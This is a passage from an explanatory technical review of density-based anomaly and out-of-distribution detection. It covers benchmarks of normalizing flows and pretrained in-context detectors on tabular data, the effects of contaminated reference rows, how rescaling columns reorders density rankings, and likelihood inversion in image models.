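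The researchers fitted the flow to half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half plus all the anomalies. Its mean AUROC was 0.858, the highest among 14 detectors. The next best were DRL (0.836) and ICL (0.821), two neural networks designed to find anomalies in tables, followed by LOF (0.817). The flow ranked first or second on 40% of the tables and ninth or lower on 6%.

ECOD, which measures how extreme each value is within its own column and adds up the results, averaged 0.743, more than 0.11 below the flow. This gap, like ABDA's advantage over HBOS on Thyroid and Kdd99, suggests that it helps to model how the columns depend on each other.

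The flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one table, yeast, where it was 0.465. It was between 0.5 and 0.6 on four others, including ALOI and speech. Values below 0.5 are common with images, and Kim and colleagues attribute their rarity here to tables having fewer and less correlated features than images. The flow also did well on most of ten further tables of image and text embeddings.

RealNVP, a more flexible flow that can stretch space by different amounts in different places, did no better, averaging 0.848. A third type, the masked autoregressive flow (MAF), trained stably on only seven tables in this study, and NICE beat it on five of those.

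### Clean rows, borrowed labels and a lenient definition

The researchers fitted the flow only to normal rows, which somebody had to separate from the anomalies first, so the result applies to novelty detection with clean reference data. ABDA's test instead included the outliers in the data used for fitting.

The researchers also used labels to choose settings. They tried up to several dozen combinations per detector, ran each one ten times on all 47 tables, and reported the average AUROC of the combination that scored highest. Every detector with adjustable settings therefore got some help from the test labels.

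Using labels to pick settings probably helped the flow only a little. Picking the best settings for each table separately, which uses the labels even more, raised the flow's score by only 0.012, compared with 0.023 for DRL and 0.112 for GOAD, another neural detector. With settings picked for each table, DRL reached 0.860, barely above the flow with the same settings for every table.

Kim and colleagues also wanted to know how often likelihood fails in a "counterintuitive" way, and they defined such a failure by comparison with other detectors. A table counts as a failure only if two conditions hold:

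- More than a share β of the rival detectors score higher than the flow.
- The smallest lead among those rivals is larger than a margin γ.

Comparing likelihood with other methods helps explain a low AUROC, which can mean either that likelihood is misleading or that the table is hard for every method. On the yeast table, 8 of the 13 other methods also scored below 0.5, and the best of them reached only 0.632.

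None of the 47 tables was a failure by this definition, but the definition is lenient. The researchers first set γ to 0.3 or more. No rival led the flow by more than 0.166 on any table, so no table could meet the second condition. They later lowered γ to 0.002 and still found no failures, but this result is weaker than it sounds because the definition uses the smallest lead. If the flow scored 0.10 on a table, twelve rivals scored 0.95 and the last one scored 0.11, the smallest lead would be 0.01, and the table would not count as a failure with γ set to 0.02.

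The plain counts are better evidence. Low likelihood had an AUROC below 0.5 on one of 47 tables, and its largest deficit against any rival method was 0.166. These results suggest that low likelihood is a sound signal on ordinary numerical tables when the reference rows are clean.

The evidence is thinner for tables that mix numbers and categories. NICE treats every column as continuous, so Kim and colleagues converted each categorical column into a set of 0/1 columns. They compared NICE with six other neural detectors on four tables made up mostly of categorical columns. NICE came first on nsl-kdd, a table of network intrusions, scoring 0.960, and second on census, scoring 0.719. They warn that their findings may not extend to tables with many strongly correlated columns, such as genomic data.

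### Penalising an uneven density

A flexible density model can overfit by placing a narrow spike of density on each training row. A new normal row that falls between the spikes then gets a low score, much as an anomaly does. Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection with Variance Stabilized Density Estimation*, changed the fitting objective to discourage this. Ordinary fitting maximises the average log-likelihood of the training rows. Their method minimises

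−(mean of log p) + λ × (variance of log p),

where both are taken over the normal training rows and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose one candidate model gives three training rows log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −7, and another gives all three −3.5. The first scores better under ordinary fitting because its mean is higher (−3). The new objective adds λ times the variance to the negative mean, and a lower total is better. The first model's variance is 8 and the second's is 0, so with λ = 0.1 their totals are 3.8 and 3.5, and the second model scores better.

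The penalty makes sense only if the density is steadier around normal rows than around anomalies. Rozner and colleagues checked this on 52 tables, 47 of them from ADBench, and found that the log-likelihood varied less among normal rows than among anomalies in all but five. In a small artificial example with three round clusters and 150 training rows, the penalty raised the AUROC from 0.798 to 0.983.

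On the 52 real tables, their method averaged 0.860, compared with 0.848 for the runner-up, ICL. They used the same learning rate and dropout (a safeguard against overfitting) for every table, so the method needs little tuning, but it again needs clean training rows. The 0.860 can't be compared directly with the 0.858 that Kim and colleagues reported for NICE, because ICL averaged 0.848 in this study and 0.821 in the Kim study. That difference is larger than most of the leads either group reports.

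### ICED, a density model without fitting

All of these methods fit a new model to each table. *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja, 2026) introduces ICED, a single trained neural network that scores the rows of a new table without changing its weights. The user supplies a set of reference rows, called the context, along with the rows to score, and the network returns a number for each of the latter. The user has no settings to choose.

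ICED is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and it learned its task from millions of artificial tables. The researchers generated each table from a distribution they had written down themselves, so they knew the exact log-density of every row. A table comes about in four steps:

1. The generator draws a mixture of 2 to 20 components. Half of the mixtures are Gaussian, and the rest use distributions with heavier tails, so that the network sees densities that fall off at different rates.
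2. It may pass the rows through a random normalizing flow, which bends the clusters into curved shapes and still allows an exact calculation of the density.
3. It may add one to five columns of categories.
4. In some tables it alters about a tenth of the cells in the rows to be scored, for example by adding noise or swapping in values from other rows. This gives the network examples that lie just outside the data.

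The third step has a weakness on mixed tables. The added categories are independent of everything else, so the artificial tables never contain a link such as the one between age and employment status. The network may still have learned such links, because part of it comes from TabICL, which was pretrained to predict one column from the others. But the network's density training did not teach it to lower the score of an unusual combination such as a retired 24-year-old.

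### ICED's loss

The training loss has two parts. For the first, the researchers rescaled the true log-densities in each table so that the 10th percentile became −1 and the 90th became 1. If those percentiles are −12 and −4, a row at −6 gets a target of 0.5 and a row at −30 gets −5.5. For rows whose targets fall within a central range, this part of the loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the target. For a row whose target is far below the range, it is zero as long as the output is also below the range. The network therefore does not have to learn exactly how improbable an extreme outlier is, since a screen does not need that precision.

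The second part measures how well the network orders rows by density. For every pair of rows, it adds log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the output for the denser row minus the output for the other. If the outputs differ by 2, a pair in the right order adds 0.13 and a pair in the wrong order adds 2.13. When the researchers removed this part, the network ordered fewer pairs correctly on new artificial tables, and it did even worse when they removed the first part.

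Because of this training, ICED returns a log-density only up to an unknown constant that differs from table to table. The scores can rank rows within a table, but they are not probabilities. ICED also gives only one number per row, without the marginal and conditional probabilities that can help users of ABDA or CrossCat find the suspicious cell.

On new artificial tables from the same generator as its training tables, ICED correctly ordered 72% to 78% of row pairs by density, where guessing would give 50%. A Gaussian mixture fitted to each table got 71% to 77% right. The shared generator gave ICED an advantage, so results on real tables matter more.

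### What contamination does to the fit

Marszałek and colleagues tested ICED and 25 other detectors on ADBench, first with only normal reference rows and then with unlabelled anomalies included in the proportions found in ADBench. The comparison shows how much a detector's success depends on someone having removed anomalies from the reference data.

| Detector | Mean AUROC, clean | Mean AUROC, contaminated | Fall |
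|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 0.892 | 0.731 | 0.161 |
| TACTIC-C | 0.887 | 0.707 | 0.180 |
| ICED | 0.883 | 0.767 | 0.116 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.879 | 0.659 | 0.220 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.871 | 0.700 | 0.171 |
| TACTIC-N | 0.850 | 0.787 | 0.063 |
| Masked autoregressive flow | 0.847 | 0.773 | 0.074 |

The best detectors score almost the same when the reference rows are clean. An ordinary Gaussian mixture, a density model that long predates neural flows, came within 0.013 of the best score. The nearest-neighbours method, which only measures how far a row lies from the closest reference rows, was almost as good. The study by Kim and colleagues included neither among the 13 methods it compared with the flow, so the flow's first place there is less impressive than it looks.

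Every detector in the table did worse when the reference rows were contaminated, and the detectors' ranking changed. The Gaussian mixture's performance fell the most. Marszałek and colleagues explain that the outliers pull the mixture towards themselves, and a hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a dataset has five columns, and 95% of its rows are normal and follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each column. The other 5% are anomalies in a distant cluster with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each column. A mixture fitted only to the normal rows gives the anomalies tiny densities, and its AUROC is almost 1. A mixture fitted to all the rows gives the anomalies their own component. That component's weight of 0.05 divides their density by 20, but the cluster is half as wide in each of the five columns, which multiplies their density by 32. The anomalies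 now get slightly higher densities than the normal rows, and the AUROC falls to about 0.39.

In this example the contaminated mixture is the more accurate model of the table. It fails as a screen because it correctly describes the anomalies as a compact group that makes up 5% of the data, so a better density model would not help.

LOF also scored higher on Shuttle when it was fitted to clean rows. It scored 0.998 when Kim and colleagues fitted it to clean rows and 0.663 when Vergari and colleagues fitted it to rows that included the outliers. The two groups used different settings and may have used different versions of the table, but LOF is bound to do worse with outliers in the training rows if they sit close together, because each one then has other outliers as neighbours.

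Kim and colleagues also tested contamination, by mixing anomalies into the flow's training rows on three tables, and found milder effects. As the anomalies rose from 1% to 5% of the number of normal rows, the AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.875 on a thyroid table, from 0.903 to 0.862 on a heart-monitoring table and from 0.920 to 0.901 on a table of letters. They call this strong robustness. Many real tables contain a larger share of anomalies, up to 40% of the rows in the collection that Rozner and colleagues used.

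ICED was the only detector to rank in the top three in both tests, placing third each time. Marszałek and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the artificial tables and the part of the loss that concerns order. Their experiments do not establish this, because they removed these ingredients one at a time only in the test on artificial tables, not in the test on contaminated real data.

### Pretraining on dirty tables

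TACTIC is an earlier detector by two of the same researchers and a colleague. Like ICED, it learned from artificial tables and needs no fitting, but it returns the probability that a row is an outlier, not a density. The researchers pretrained one version, TACTIC-C, with clean reference rows and another, TACTIC-N, with reference rows that included anomalies.

Each version did better under the conditions it had trained for. TACTIC-C led by 0.037 when the reference rows were clean, and TACTIC-N led by 0.080 when they contained anomalies. TACTIC-N also had the highest score of all 26 detectors in the contaminated test. Users need to know whether their table is clean to choose between the two versions, but that is often what they are using a detector to find out. ICED's training altered only the rows to be scored, so adding anomalies to the reference rows during pretraining might improve ICED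 too.

Pretraining alone does not make a good detector. TabPFN, a network that predicts one column of a table from the others, can be used as a density model through the chain rule. It predicts the first column, then the second given the first, and so on, and the product of these probabilities is the row's density. Used this way, it averaged 0.846 on clean data, lower than a Gaussian mixture, and took about 50 times as long as ICED. TabEBM, which derives its scores from a pretrained classifier, averaged 0.529 on clean data and 0.487 on contaminated data, which is no better than guessing.

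Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *uLEAD-TabPFN*, use TabPFN differently. Their detector first compresses each row into a shorter list of numbers, z₁ to z_p. TabPFN then predicts each number from the others, using a sample of normal rows as its reference, and a small extra network estimates how far off such predictions usually are. The score of a row is

score = average over j of (z_j − predicted z_j)² / (usual squared error for z_j).

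A miss of the same size counts for less where normal rows are hard to predict. Suppose the prediction for one number is 40 and the actual value is 46. If predictions in that region usually miss by 3, the number contributes 4 to the average, but if they usually miss by 12, it contributes only 0.25.

This score measures broken relations between columns, much like the conditional probabilities that revealed the conflict between age and status. Unlike a log-likelihood, it does not penalise a row for being in a region where values are widely spread. Across 57 ADBench datasets, the method had the best average rank on those with a medium or large number of columns. On the datasets with the most columns, its average AUROC was about 2.8% higher than that of the best competing method. Lu and colleagues also found that it worked on some datasets where many other detectors perform poorly, so it may be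 useful alongside a density model. It requires clean rows and some training for each table.

### How much a user can leave to the machine

Fitting the model now takes little or no human work. ABDA selects distributions automatically, the method of Rozner and colleagues uses nearly the same settings across datasets, and ICED has no settings. Users can rank the rows of an unfamiliar table without labels, and on most benchmark tables the ranking is much better than chance.

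The best detector for clean data can be mediocre on contaminated data, and without labels the user can't compute AUROC to check. On a table like yeast or Aloi, the ranking would be close to random but look as orderly as on any other table. Pretrained networks also have limits on table size. ICED was trained on tables with 2 to 50 columns and 200 to 2,000 reference rows, whereas some of the benchmark tables have over 1,000 columns or several hundred thousand rows. The researchers suggest sampling the rows when a table is too long.

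It is also unclear how the automatic models for tables with mixed data types compare with the newer detectors. The studies by Kim, Rozner, Marszałek and their colleagues don't include ABDA or CrossCat in their comparisons. ABDA was tested on ten tables with outliers in the data used to fit it, much like the contaminated test on ADBench, but the tables and settings differ too much to compare average results.

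An average AUROC is also a poor guide to how much work a screen would create. Suppose the scores of normal rows and anomalies follow two bell curves of equal width. At ICED's clean average of 0.883, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal rows would catch about 52% of the anomalies. At its contaminated average of 0.767, the same threshold would catch about 27%. At that lower rate, a reviewer of a training set of 100,000 rows with 1,000 anomalies would have to read about 5,200 flagged rows to find 270 anomalies, and the other 730 would stay in the data.

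## What can a density score miss even when the model is perfect?

The detectors in those benchmark tests all used imperfect models, but a better fit would not necessarily catch the anomalies they missed. Le Lan and Dinh show that even if a model returned the true density of every record, the ranking of the records would still depend on the form in which somebody chose to record the data.

They start from the principle that, given unlimited data and a fully flexible model, a detector should give the same result for a record in every representation that preserves its information. Classification meets this standard, but density thresholds do not. The correct label for a photograph of a cat, for example, does not change when someone encrypts the file.

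### Rescaling a column can reorder its rows

Density is probability per unit, so it falls wherever a rescaling stretches the axis and rises wherever the rescaling squeezes it. If a smooth, invertible function f turns a column x into z = f(x), then

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|,

where f′(x) is the local stretch. This is the one-column version of the formula behind normalizing flows.

A change of units, such as from centimetres to metres, rescales the axis equally everywhere, so complete rows keep their order by density. Taking logarithms can change that order because it stretches the axis at x by a factor of 1/x, which is larger for small values.

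Suppose a table gives each person's income as a multiple of the median, and the logarithms of these incomes follow a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (Incomes then follow a lognormal distribution.)

| Income | Density on the raw scale | Density on the log scale | People further out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.282 | 0.028 | 1.1% earn less |
| 3.0 | 0.073 | 0.218 | 13.6% earn more |

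On the raw scale, an income of 0.1 is 3.9 times as dense as an income of 3.0. On the log scale, the income of 3.0 is 7.7 times as dense as the income of 0.1. Both columns of densities are exact and describe the same people.

The choice of scale greatly changes whom a screen flags. Suppose it flags the 500 people with the lowest density out of 10,000. On the raw scale, it flags about 499 people who earn more than 5.2 times the median and one who earns less than 0.026 times the median. On the log scale, it flags 250 people who earn more than 7.1 times the median and 250 who earn less than 0.14 times the median. Only the log-scale screen flags someone who earns a tenth of the median, and only the raw-scale screen flags someone who earns six times the median.

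An automatic model does not solve this problem. ABDA chooses the distribution for each column, but the column's scale is set by whoever prepared the table. If a user added the lognormal distribution to ABDA's dictionary, ABDA might fit the raw incomes perfectly, but it would still compute density per unit of raw income and flag almost nobody except high earners.

### Any ranking is possible

Le Lan and Dinh take the argument to its limit. If we replace each income with its percentile, meaning the share of people who earn less, the values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Everyone then has a density of exactly 1, so no density threshold can separate one person from another.

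The same trick works for several continuous columns. The first column becomes a percentile, and each later column becomes a percentile among rows that match on all the earlier ones. In a table of heights and weights, each weight would become a percentile among people of the same height. A person at 0.001 would be very light for their height but would have the same density as a person at 0.5.

Their first proposition goes further. Take any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, and any distribution whose density is positive throughout a convex region. An invertible change of representation then exists that gives every record x the density s(x). The construction leaves all columns alone except the last, which it replaces by

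z = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt,

with the other columns held fixed. The stretch at x is p(x)/s(x), and dividing p(x) by this stretch leaves s(x).

In the income table, for example, someone could stretch the part of the scale between 0.9 and 1.1 a hundredfold and leave the rest unchanged. The density at the median would drop from 0.40 to 0.004, below the density at eight times the median, so the screen would rank median earners as more unusual than people who earn eight times as much.

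Le Lan and Dinh are more concerned about processing done before the data arrived than about people tampering with data to mislead a detector, which they accept is rare. Camera makers tune sensors for particular uses, and software compresses the range of brightness or shrinks the image. Tabular data can also be processed beforehand. A credit score or a deprivation index is the output of a formula that the analyst may never have seen, and equal steps in it may not mean equal differences between people.

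The proposition proves that bad representations exist, but not how common they are. The normalizing flow that Kim and colleagues tested had an AUROC above 0.5 on 46 of 47 tables, which suggests that the usual scales of numerical columns seldom reverse the ranking. A screen with an AUROC above 0.5 can still miss a whole class of anomalies, as the raw income screen misses the very poor.

Fixing the distribution in advance does not make density a reliable sign of unusual records either. Many neural methods learn to map their data to a standard Gaussian, and a user might then flag records far from the centre. Le Lan and Dinh's second proposition shows that, for any two records in a table with at least two continuous columns, some invertible map swaps their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The proof first spreads the data evenly over a square or cube, then rotates a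 small region so that the two records trade places, and finally undoes the first step. The rotation keeps the spread even, so undoing the first step restores the original distribution with the two records exchanged. A network's outputs can therefore form a perfect Gaussian even when the records farthest from the centre are not the unusual ones.

Le Lan and Dinh also built an example that a reader can judge by eye. They generated 15,625 pixels, each described by three colour values, and arranged them in a square image. Nearly all were shades of black, spread over a cube with sides of 10 units. About one in a thousand was white, confined to a cube with sides of 1 unit, and about one in ten thousand was a particular dark grey, in another cube of that size. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but its densities require 1/1001.)

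The black pixels are a thousand times as common as the white ones but are spread over a thousand times the volume, so both have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey pixels have a density of 0.0001. A screen that used the exact density would flag one or two dark grey pixels, which are hard to see against the black, and pass about sixteen white ones that stand out.

### Adding probabilities to densities

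The choice of scale matters more in tables that mix categories and numbers, because the score combines probabilities with densities. *Outlier Detection on Mixed-Type Data* (2016) sets a single threshold on the negative log-likelihood of a whole row, and ABDA likewise multiplies the probabilities of categories by the densities of numbers, which amounts to adding their logs.

A category's probability cannot exceed 1, whereas a density can take any positive value. In complete rows, this difference in level is harmless because it adds the same constant to every score. But a nonlinear rescaling changes the gaps between scores. Moving the incomes from the raw scale to the log scale changes the gap between the scores for incomes of 0.1 and 3.0 by the natural logarithm of 30, or 3.4, which is as large as the whole penalty for belonging to a category that holds one row in thirty.

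*Robust Variational Autoencoders for Outlier Detection and Repair of Mixed-Type Data* (Eduardo, Nazábal and colleagues, 2019) warns that continuous columns often dominate the sum. One reason is that a Gaussian penalty grows with the square of the distance from the mean. A value five standard deviations out lowers the log-density by 12.5 compared with a value at the mean, as much as a category that occurs once in about 270,000 rows. Few categories are that rare, so one bad number can outweigh several wrong categories. Column types can also contribute so unequally to a neural model's training objective that it models some columns poorly in favour of others, according to *VAEM* (2020).

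**Repeated values.** If a continuous column contains one exact value many times, that single point has positive probability, and no finite density is correct there. Suppose 0.5% of patients have a weight of 999 kg because a form uses that number for "unknown", and the other weights have a standard deviation of 15 kg. A model can fit the 999s with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 0.01 kg, which gives those rows a log-likelihood of −1.6, compared with −3.6 for the most typical real weight. Making that Gaussian ten times narrower adds another 2.3 to the placeholder rows' score, and only the prior or some other limit on the width stops the narrowing.

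Rounding has a similar effect. If most clinics record height to the nearest centimetre, a flexible model can put a spike at each whole number. A more precise reading of 170.3 cm then falls between the spikes and looks unusual. Coding categories as numbers, which *Moment-Based Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Mixed Data* (2026) describes as common, also fills columns with repeated values.

One remedy is to score a recorded height of 170 cm by the probability of a height between 169.5 and 170.5 cm, which is about 4% in the model from the first example. This is a true probability, so it can be compared with the probability of a category, and stretching the axis does not change it. But somebody has to choose the intervals, and using equal steps of income in one case and equal steps of log income in the other would reproduce the two contradictory rankings of rich and poor.

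**Split categories.** Le Lan and Dinh note that a similar freedom exists for discrete data, where the person who defines the categories decides which records count as the same. If 4% of the people in a table are nurses, the occupation column contributes −3.2 to a nurse's score. If the table instead divides nurses into forty equally common specialities, each nurse gets −6.9, although nothing about the nurses has changed. A vague code such as "other" has the opposite effect and can make a mixture of very odd jobs look common. (Language models face the same issue in the way they divide text into tokens.)

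**Missing cells.** Changing a column's units can reorder rows when some of them have gaps. For a person of average height, 170 cm, the height column contributes −3.2 to the score in centimetres and +1.4 in metres. An empty cell contributes 0 in either unit. A row with no height therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical row for that person if the table uses centimetres, and lower if it uses metres.

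Programming languages for probability models have the same fault. Jacobs, in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (2021), describes programs that observe different quantities on different runs, so their conclusions change with the units. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) restates one such case, in which a program observes a height along one path and a weight along another, and its answer depends on whether the height is in metres or centimetres. Jacobs adds that the answer also should not depend on whether sound is measured by energy density or in decibels, which are logarithmic and so raise the same problem as the income example.

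Some of the cell-by-cell checks avoid these difficulties. In the two-cluster model, the probability of being retired at the age of 24 was 2%, and it stays at 2% if the table records age in months or as a logarithm. Either change multiplies the joint density and the density of age by the same factor, which cancels when one is divided by the other. The density of age given retirement does change. *Outlier detection for mixed-type data* (2023) uses a related method that scores a row's categories and numbers separately, then looks for links between them and tests whether the numbers predict the row's actual category.

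### Ratios need a stated alternative

Le Lan and Dinh's preferred solution is to score a record by the ratio of two densities, one for ordinary data and one for anomalies. Rescaling the data divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio does not change. However, someone has to specify how anomalies are distributed.

A plain density threshold also contains such an assumption, Bishop's constant density for foreign records, and a density that is constant on one scale may not be constant on another. If the density is constant over raw income, an erroneous value between 1 and 2 is ten times as likely as one between 0.1 and 0.2, but if it is constant over log income, the two are equally likely. An analyst who expects misplaced decimal points, which can shift a value by a factor of ten in either direction, therefore has a reason to take logarithms. The raw scale makes more sense if the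 errors come from an instrument that adds a random amount to each reading.

Choosing columns in this way brings in prior knowledge, and people who know the data often do it without thinking of it as a statistical assumption. A labour economist would probably take the logarithm of income, and a clinician might replace weight with body mass index. Vergari and colleagues see a similar role for the user in choosing the dictionary of distributions, to which a demographer might add the Gompertz and Weibull. But the dictionary affects only how well the model fits, while the columns also determine what the density means.

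Eduardo and colleagues added an explicit model of outliers to a neural network that compresses each row into a short list of numbers and predicts every cell from that list. They assume each cell comes either from the clean distribution that the network predicts or from a fixed outlier distribution, which is uniform for categories and a wide Gaussian for numbers. A cell's score is −log(probability that the cell is clean), and a row's score is the sum over its cells.

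This is Bishop's rule applied one cell at a time. Under the earlier assumptions about foreign heights, a height of 170 cm scores 0.001, 190 cm scores 0.009 and 210 cm scores 1.6. The scores are the same if heights are measured in metres. Ordinary cells score almost 0, as empty cells do, so empty cells no longer affect a row's rank much.

Eduardo and colleagues tested the score by corrupting cells at random in four tables, three of which included both numbers and categories. The new score ranked the corrupted rows better than the summed log-likelihoods did. Both scores used the same fitted model, so the improvement came from the scoring rule. The test somewhat favoured the new score because the researchers drew the false categories from a uniform distribution, as their outlier model assumed, but they report similar results for other kinds of noise.

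On the ten tables from ABDA's own test, the ratio method averaged an AUROC of 0.853 against ABDA's 0.801 and scored higher on seven. It reached 0.999 on Shuttle, where ABDA had failed for no clear reason. The two methods use different models as well as different scoring rules, so the lead cannot be credited to the ratio alone.

### No score works against every alternative

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no score for judging single records works against every alternative distribution, so a user still has to choose an alternative. For practically any score, even one computed from the exact reference density, there is some alternative against which it does no better than guessing.

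The proof relies on a score reducing each record to one number, so that many different records share the same score. A foreign distribution can differ from the reference distribution only in how probability is divided among records with the same score. The scores of foreign and reference records then have identical distributions, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

For example, suppose two unrelated measurements each follow a Gaussian centred on zero, and a faulty device changes the sign of the second whenever it differs from the sign of the first. Because each Gaussian is symmetric about zero, changing the sign leaves a record's density the same, so a density screen cannot detect the fault. A plot of a hundred faulty records would reveal it, because half of the plane would be empty. The theorem concerns decisions about one record at a time, such as those a screen makes when it must accept or reject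 each input as it arrives.

A different score could catch this fault by checking the signs, but it would miss some other foreign distribution. A claim to detect "anything unusual" is therefore incomplete until someone names the kinds of unusual record it covers, though the theorem does not imply that a given score's blind spots matter in practice.

The exact model of the reference data may not be the best one for detecting a particular kind of foreign data, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show with a one-variable example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Their reference data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and their foreign data a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A density screen with the exact model flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.855. If the model wrongly places the reference mean far below 0, the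 screen flags only high values, and the AUROC rises to 0.921.

### Is poor estimation the real cause?

These arguments show what can go wrong even with a perfect model, but researchers dispute whether they explain the failures observed in practice. In the best-known failures, models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles give higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on.

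Zhang and colleagues argue that the observed failures must come from errors in the models' density estimates. They reason that a collection of animals and vehicles would never produce a house number, so the true density of a house number is zero, and no rescaling can raise it above a positive density. An exact model would therefore separate house numbers from animals and vehicles perfectly.

They also show how small such an error can be. Suppose the reference data are spread evenly over a million possible records, and there are 10,000 foreign ones. A model that moves 1% of its probability to the foreign records gives each of them a probability of 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 left for each reference record. The screen then ranks every foreign record as more normal than every reference record, so its AUROC is 0. Yet the average log-likelihood of reference data drops only from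 −13.816 to −13.826, so a developer who checked the model on held-out reference data would see nothing wrong. With 100 foreign records, moving about 0.01% of the probability is enough to produce the same ranking, and the average drops by about 0.0001.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained an image model on pictures of clothing while penalising it for giving high likelihood to handwritten digits. The AUROC for detecting digits rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of clothing changed only from −1550 to −1562. This type of model can therefore fit the clothing almost as well without failing to detect the digits. But the researchers had to show it digits during training, and a user cannot do the same without knowing what unusual inputs to expect.

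The argument assumes that the two kinds of image never overlap, which Zhang and colleagues themselves call untestable. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest Gaussian noise in the pixels would make every image possible, so the true density would be positive everywhere and their propositions would apply. Even so, the reply is a weak explanation of the failures. With very slight noise, the density of a house-number image would be positive but extremely small, and only an equally extreme rescaling could raise it above the density of an ordinary photograph.

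*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) offers another explanation, which applies even when the model fits well. A model's samples may not fall in the region where its density is highest. *Resultant* (2024) calls the failure unresolved and attributes it to both the data and the models.

Li and colleagues added evidence that fitting a density model better does not necessarily make it a better screen. They fitted Gaussian mixtures to embeddings of photographs, the vectors a trained network uses to represent them, and found that detection of foreign images improved steadily as they deliberately made the fit worse. Among normalizing flows of different sizes trained on faces, those with higher likelihoods on faces were not consistently better at detecting other images. These results do not refute Zhang and colleagues, whose example with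 a million records shows that likelihood on reference data reveals almost nothing about the density elsewhere. But they mean that a developer cannot choose a good screen by picking the model with the best fit.

In tables, a perfect density model gives impossible records a density of zero, but it can miss records that are unusual and possible. A discharge date earlier than the admission date is impossible, so a screen that misses it has a badly fitted model. A retired 24-year-old and a person living on a tenth of the median income are both possible, and how they rank depends partly on how someone set up the columns, however well the model fits.

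## Why do image models give foreign images high likelihood?

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested Bishop's proposal on neural density models of images. They found the failure on house numbers described above, which is a case of likelihood inversion, where a model gives foreign data higher likelihood than the data it was trained on. They had expected a well-fitted model to give the highest likelihoods to images like its training data.

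### House numbers against animals and vehicles

Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow for images. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of subjects such as dogs, horses and trucks. They then scored CIFAR-10 photographs kept out of training and pictures of house numbers from a collection called SVHN. Images in both collections have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values per image. They ran a second test with two collections of grey images, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

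The results are in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Test images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
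| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The difference of 1.075 bits per value between CIFAR-10 and SVHN adds up to about 2,290 on the natural-log scale over an image's 3,072 values. By comparison, the retired 24-year-old in the earlier example scored only about five below the retired 74-year-old.

The whole distribution of scores for house numbers lay higher, so a few odd images did not cause the difference. The inversion also appeared when the researchers scored house numbers with Glow models trained on CelebA (celebrity faces) or ImageNet (a large, varied collection of photographs). Two other kinds of density model had the same problem: PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and the variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short vector and reconstructs it.

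Later work measured this failure. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow's likelihood on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which means the SVHN house number scored higher than the CIFAR-10 photograph in about 94% of pairs. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports 0.081 for a variational autoencoder on the same two datasets, and 0.161 for clothing against digits.

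Reversing the ranking would change the AUROC from 0.064 to 0.936, but the user would have to know in advance what kind of foreign image to expect. When Kim and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers and treated CIFAR-10 as foreign, the model's AUROC was 0.99 without reversal.

Nalisnick and colleagues also scored images of a single flat colour. The model trained on CIFAR-10 gave these 0.589 bits per dimension, a far higher likelihood than it gave real photographs. A screen built on this model would pass blank frames from a broken camera. Random noise, by contrast, gets low likelihood, and the 2021 study found that likelihood separated it perfectly from CIFAR-10.

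Several simple explanations failed. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped, because house numbers scored higher throughout. Another possible cause was the term in a flow's formula that corrects for stretching, since this term raised the house numbers' scores above those of the photographs. But the house numbers also scored higher in a version of Glow where the term is the same for every image.

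### Likelihood rewards low entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the inversion with entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The entropy H(Q) of a distribution Q is the average of −log q(x) over records from Q, so it is higher for more varied data. The KL divergence KL(Q‖M) is the average of log q(x) − log m(x) over the same records. It measures how far their log-likelihood under a model M falls, on average, below their log-likelihood under the true density q, and it is never negative.

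Let P be the distribution of the reference data, Q that of the foreign data, and M the model fitted to P. For the foreign data, adding and subtracting log q(x) gives

average of log m(x) over Q = −H(Q) − KL(Q‖M).

The same step for the reference data gives −H(P) − KL(P‖M). Subtracting the first result from the second gives the average gap between reference and foreign records:

gap = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P).

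A positive gap means that reference records score higher on average, which a screen needs. The gap grows when the model fits the foreign data badly and shrinks when it fits the reference data badly. The last two terms don't depend on the model. If the foreign data are much less varied than the reference data, these terms can make the gap negative even when M is perfect.

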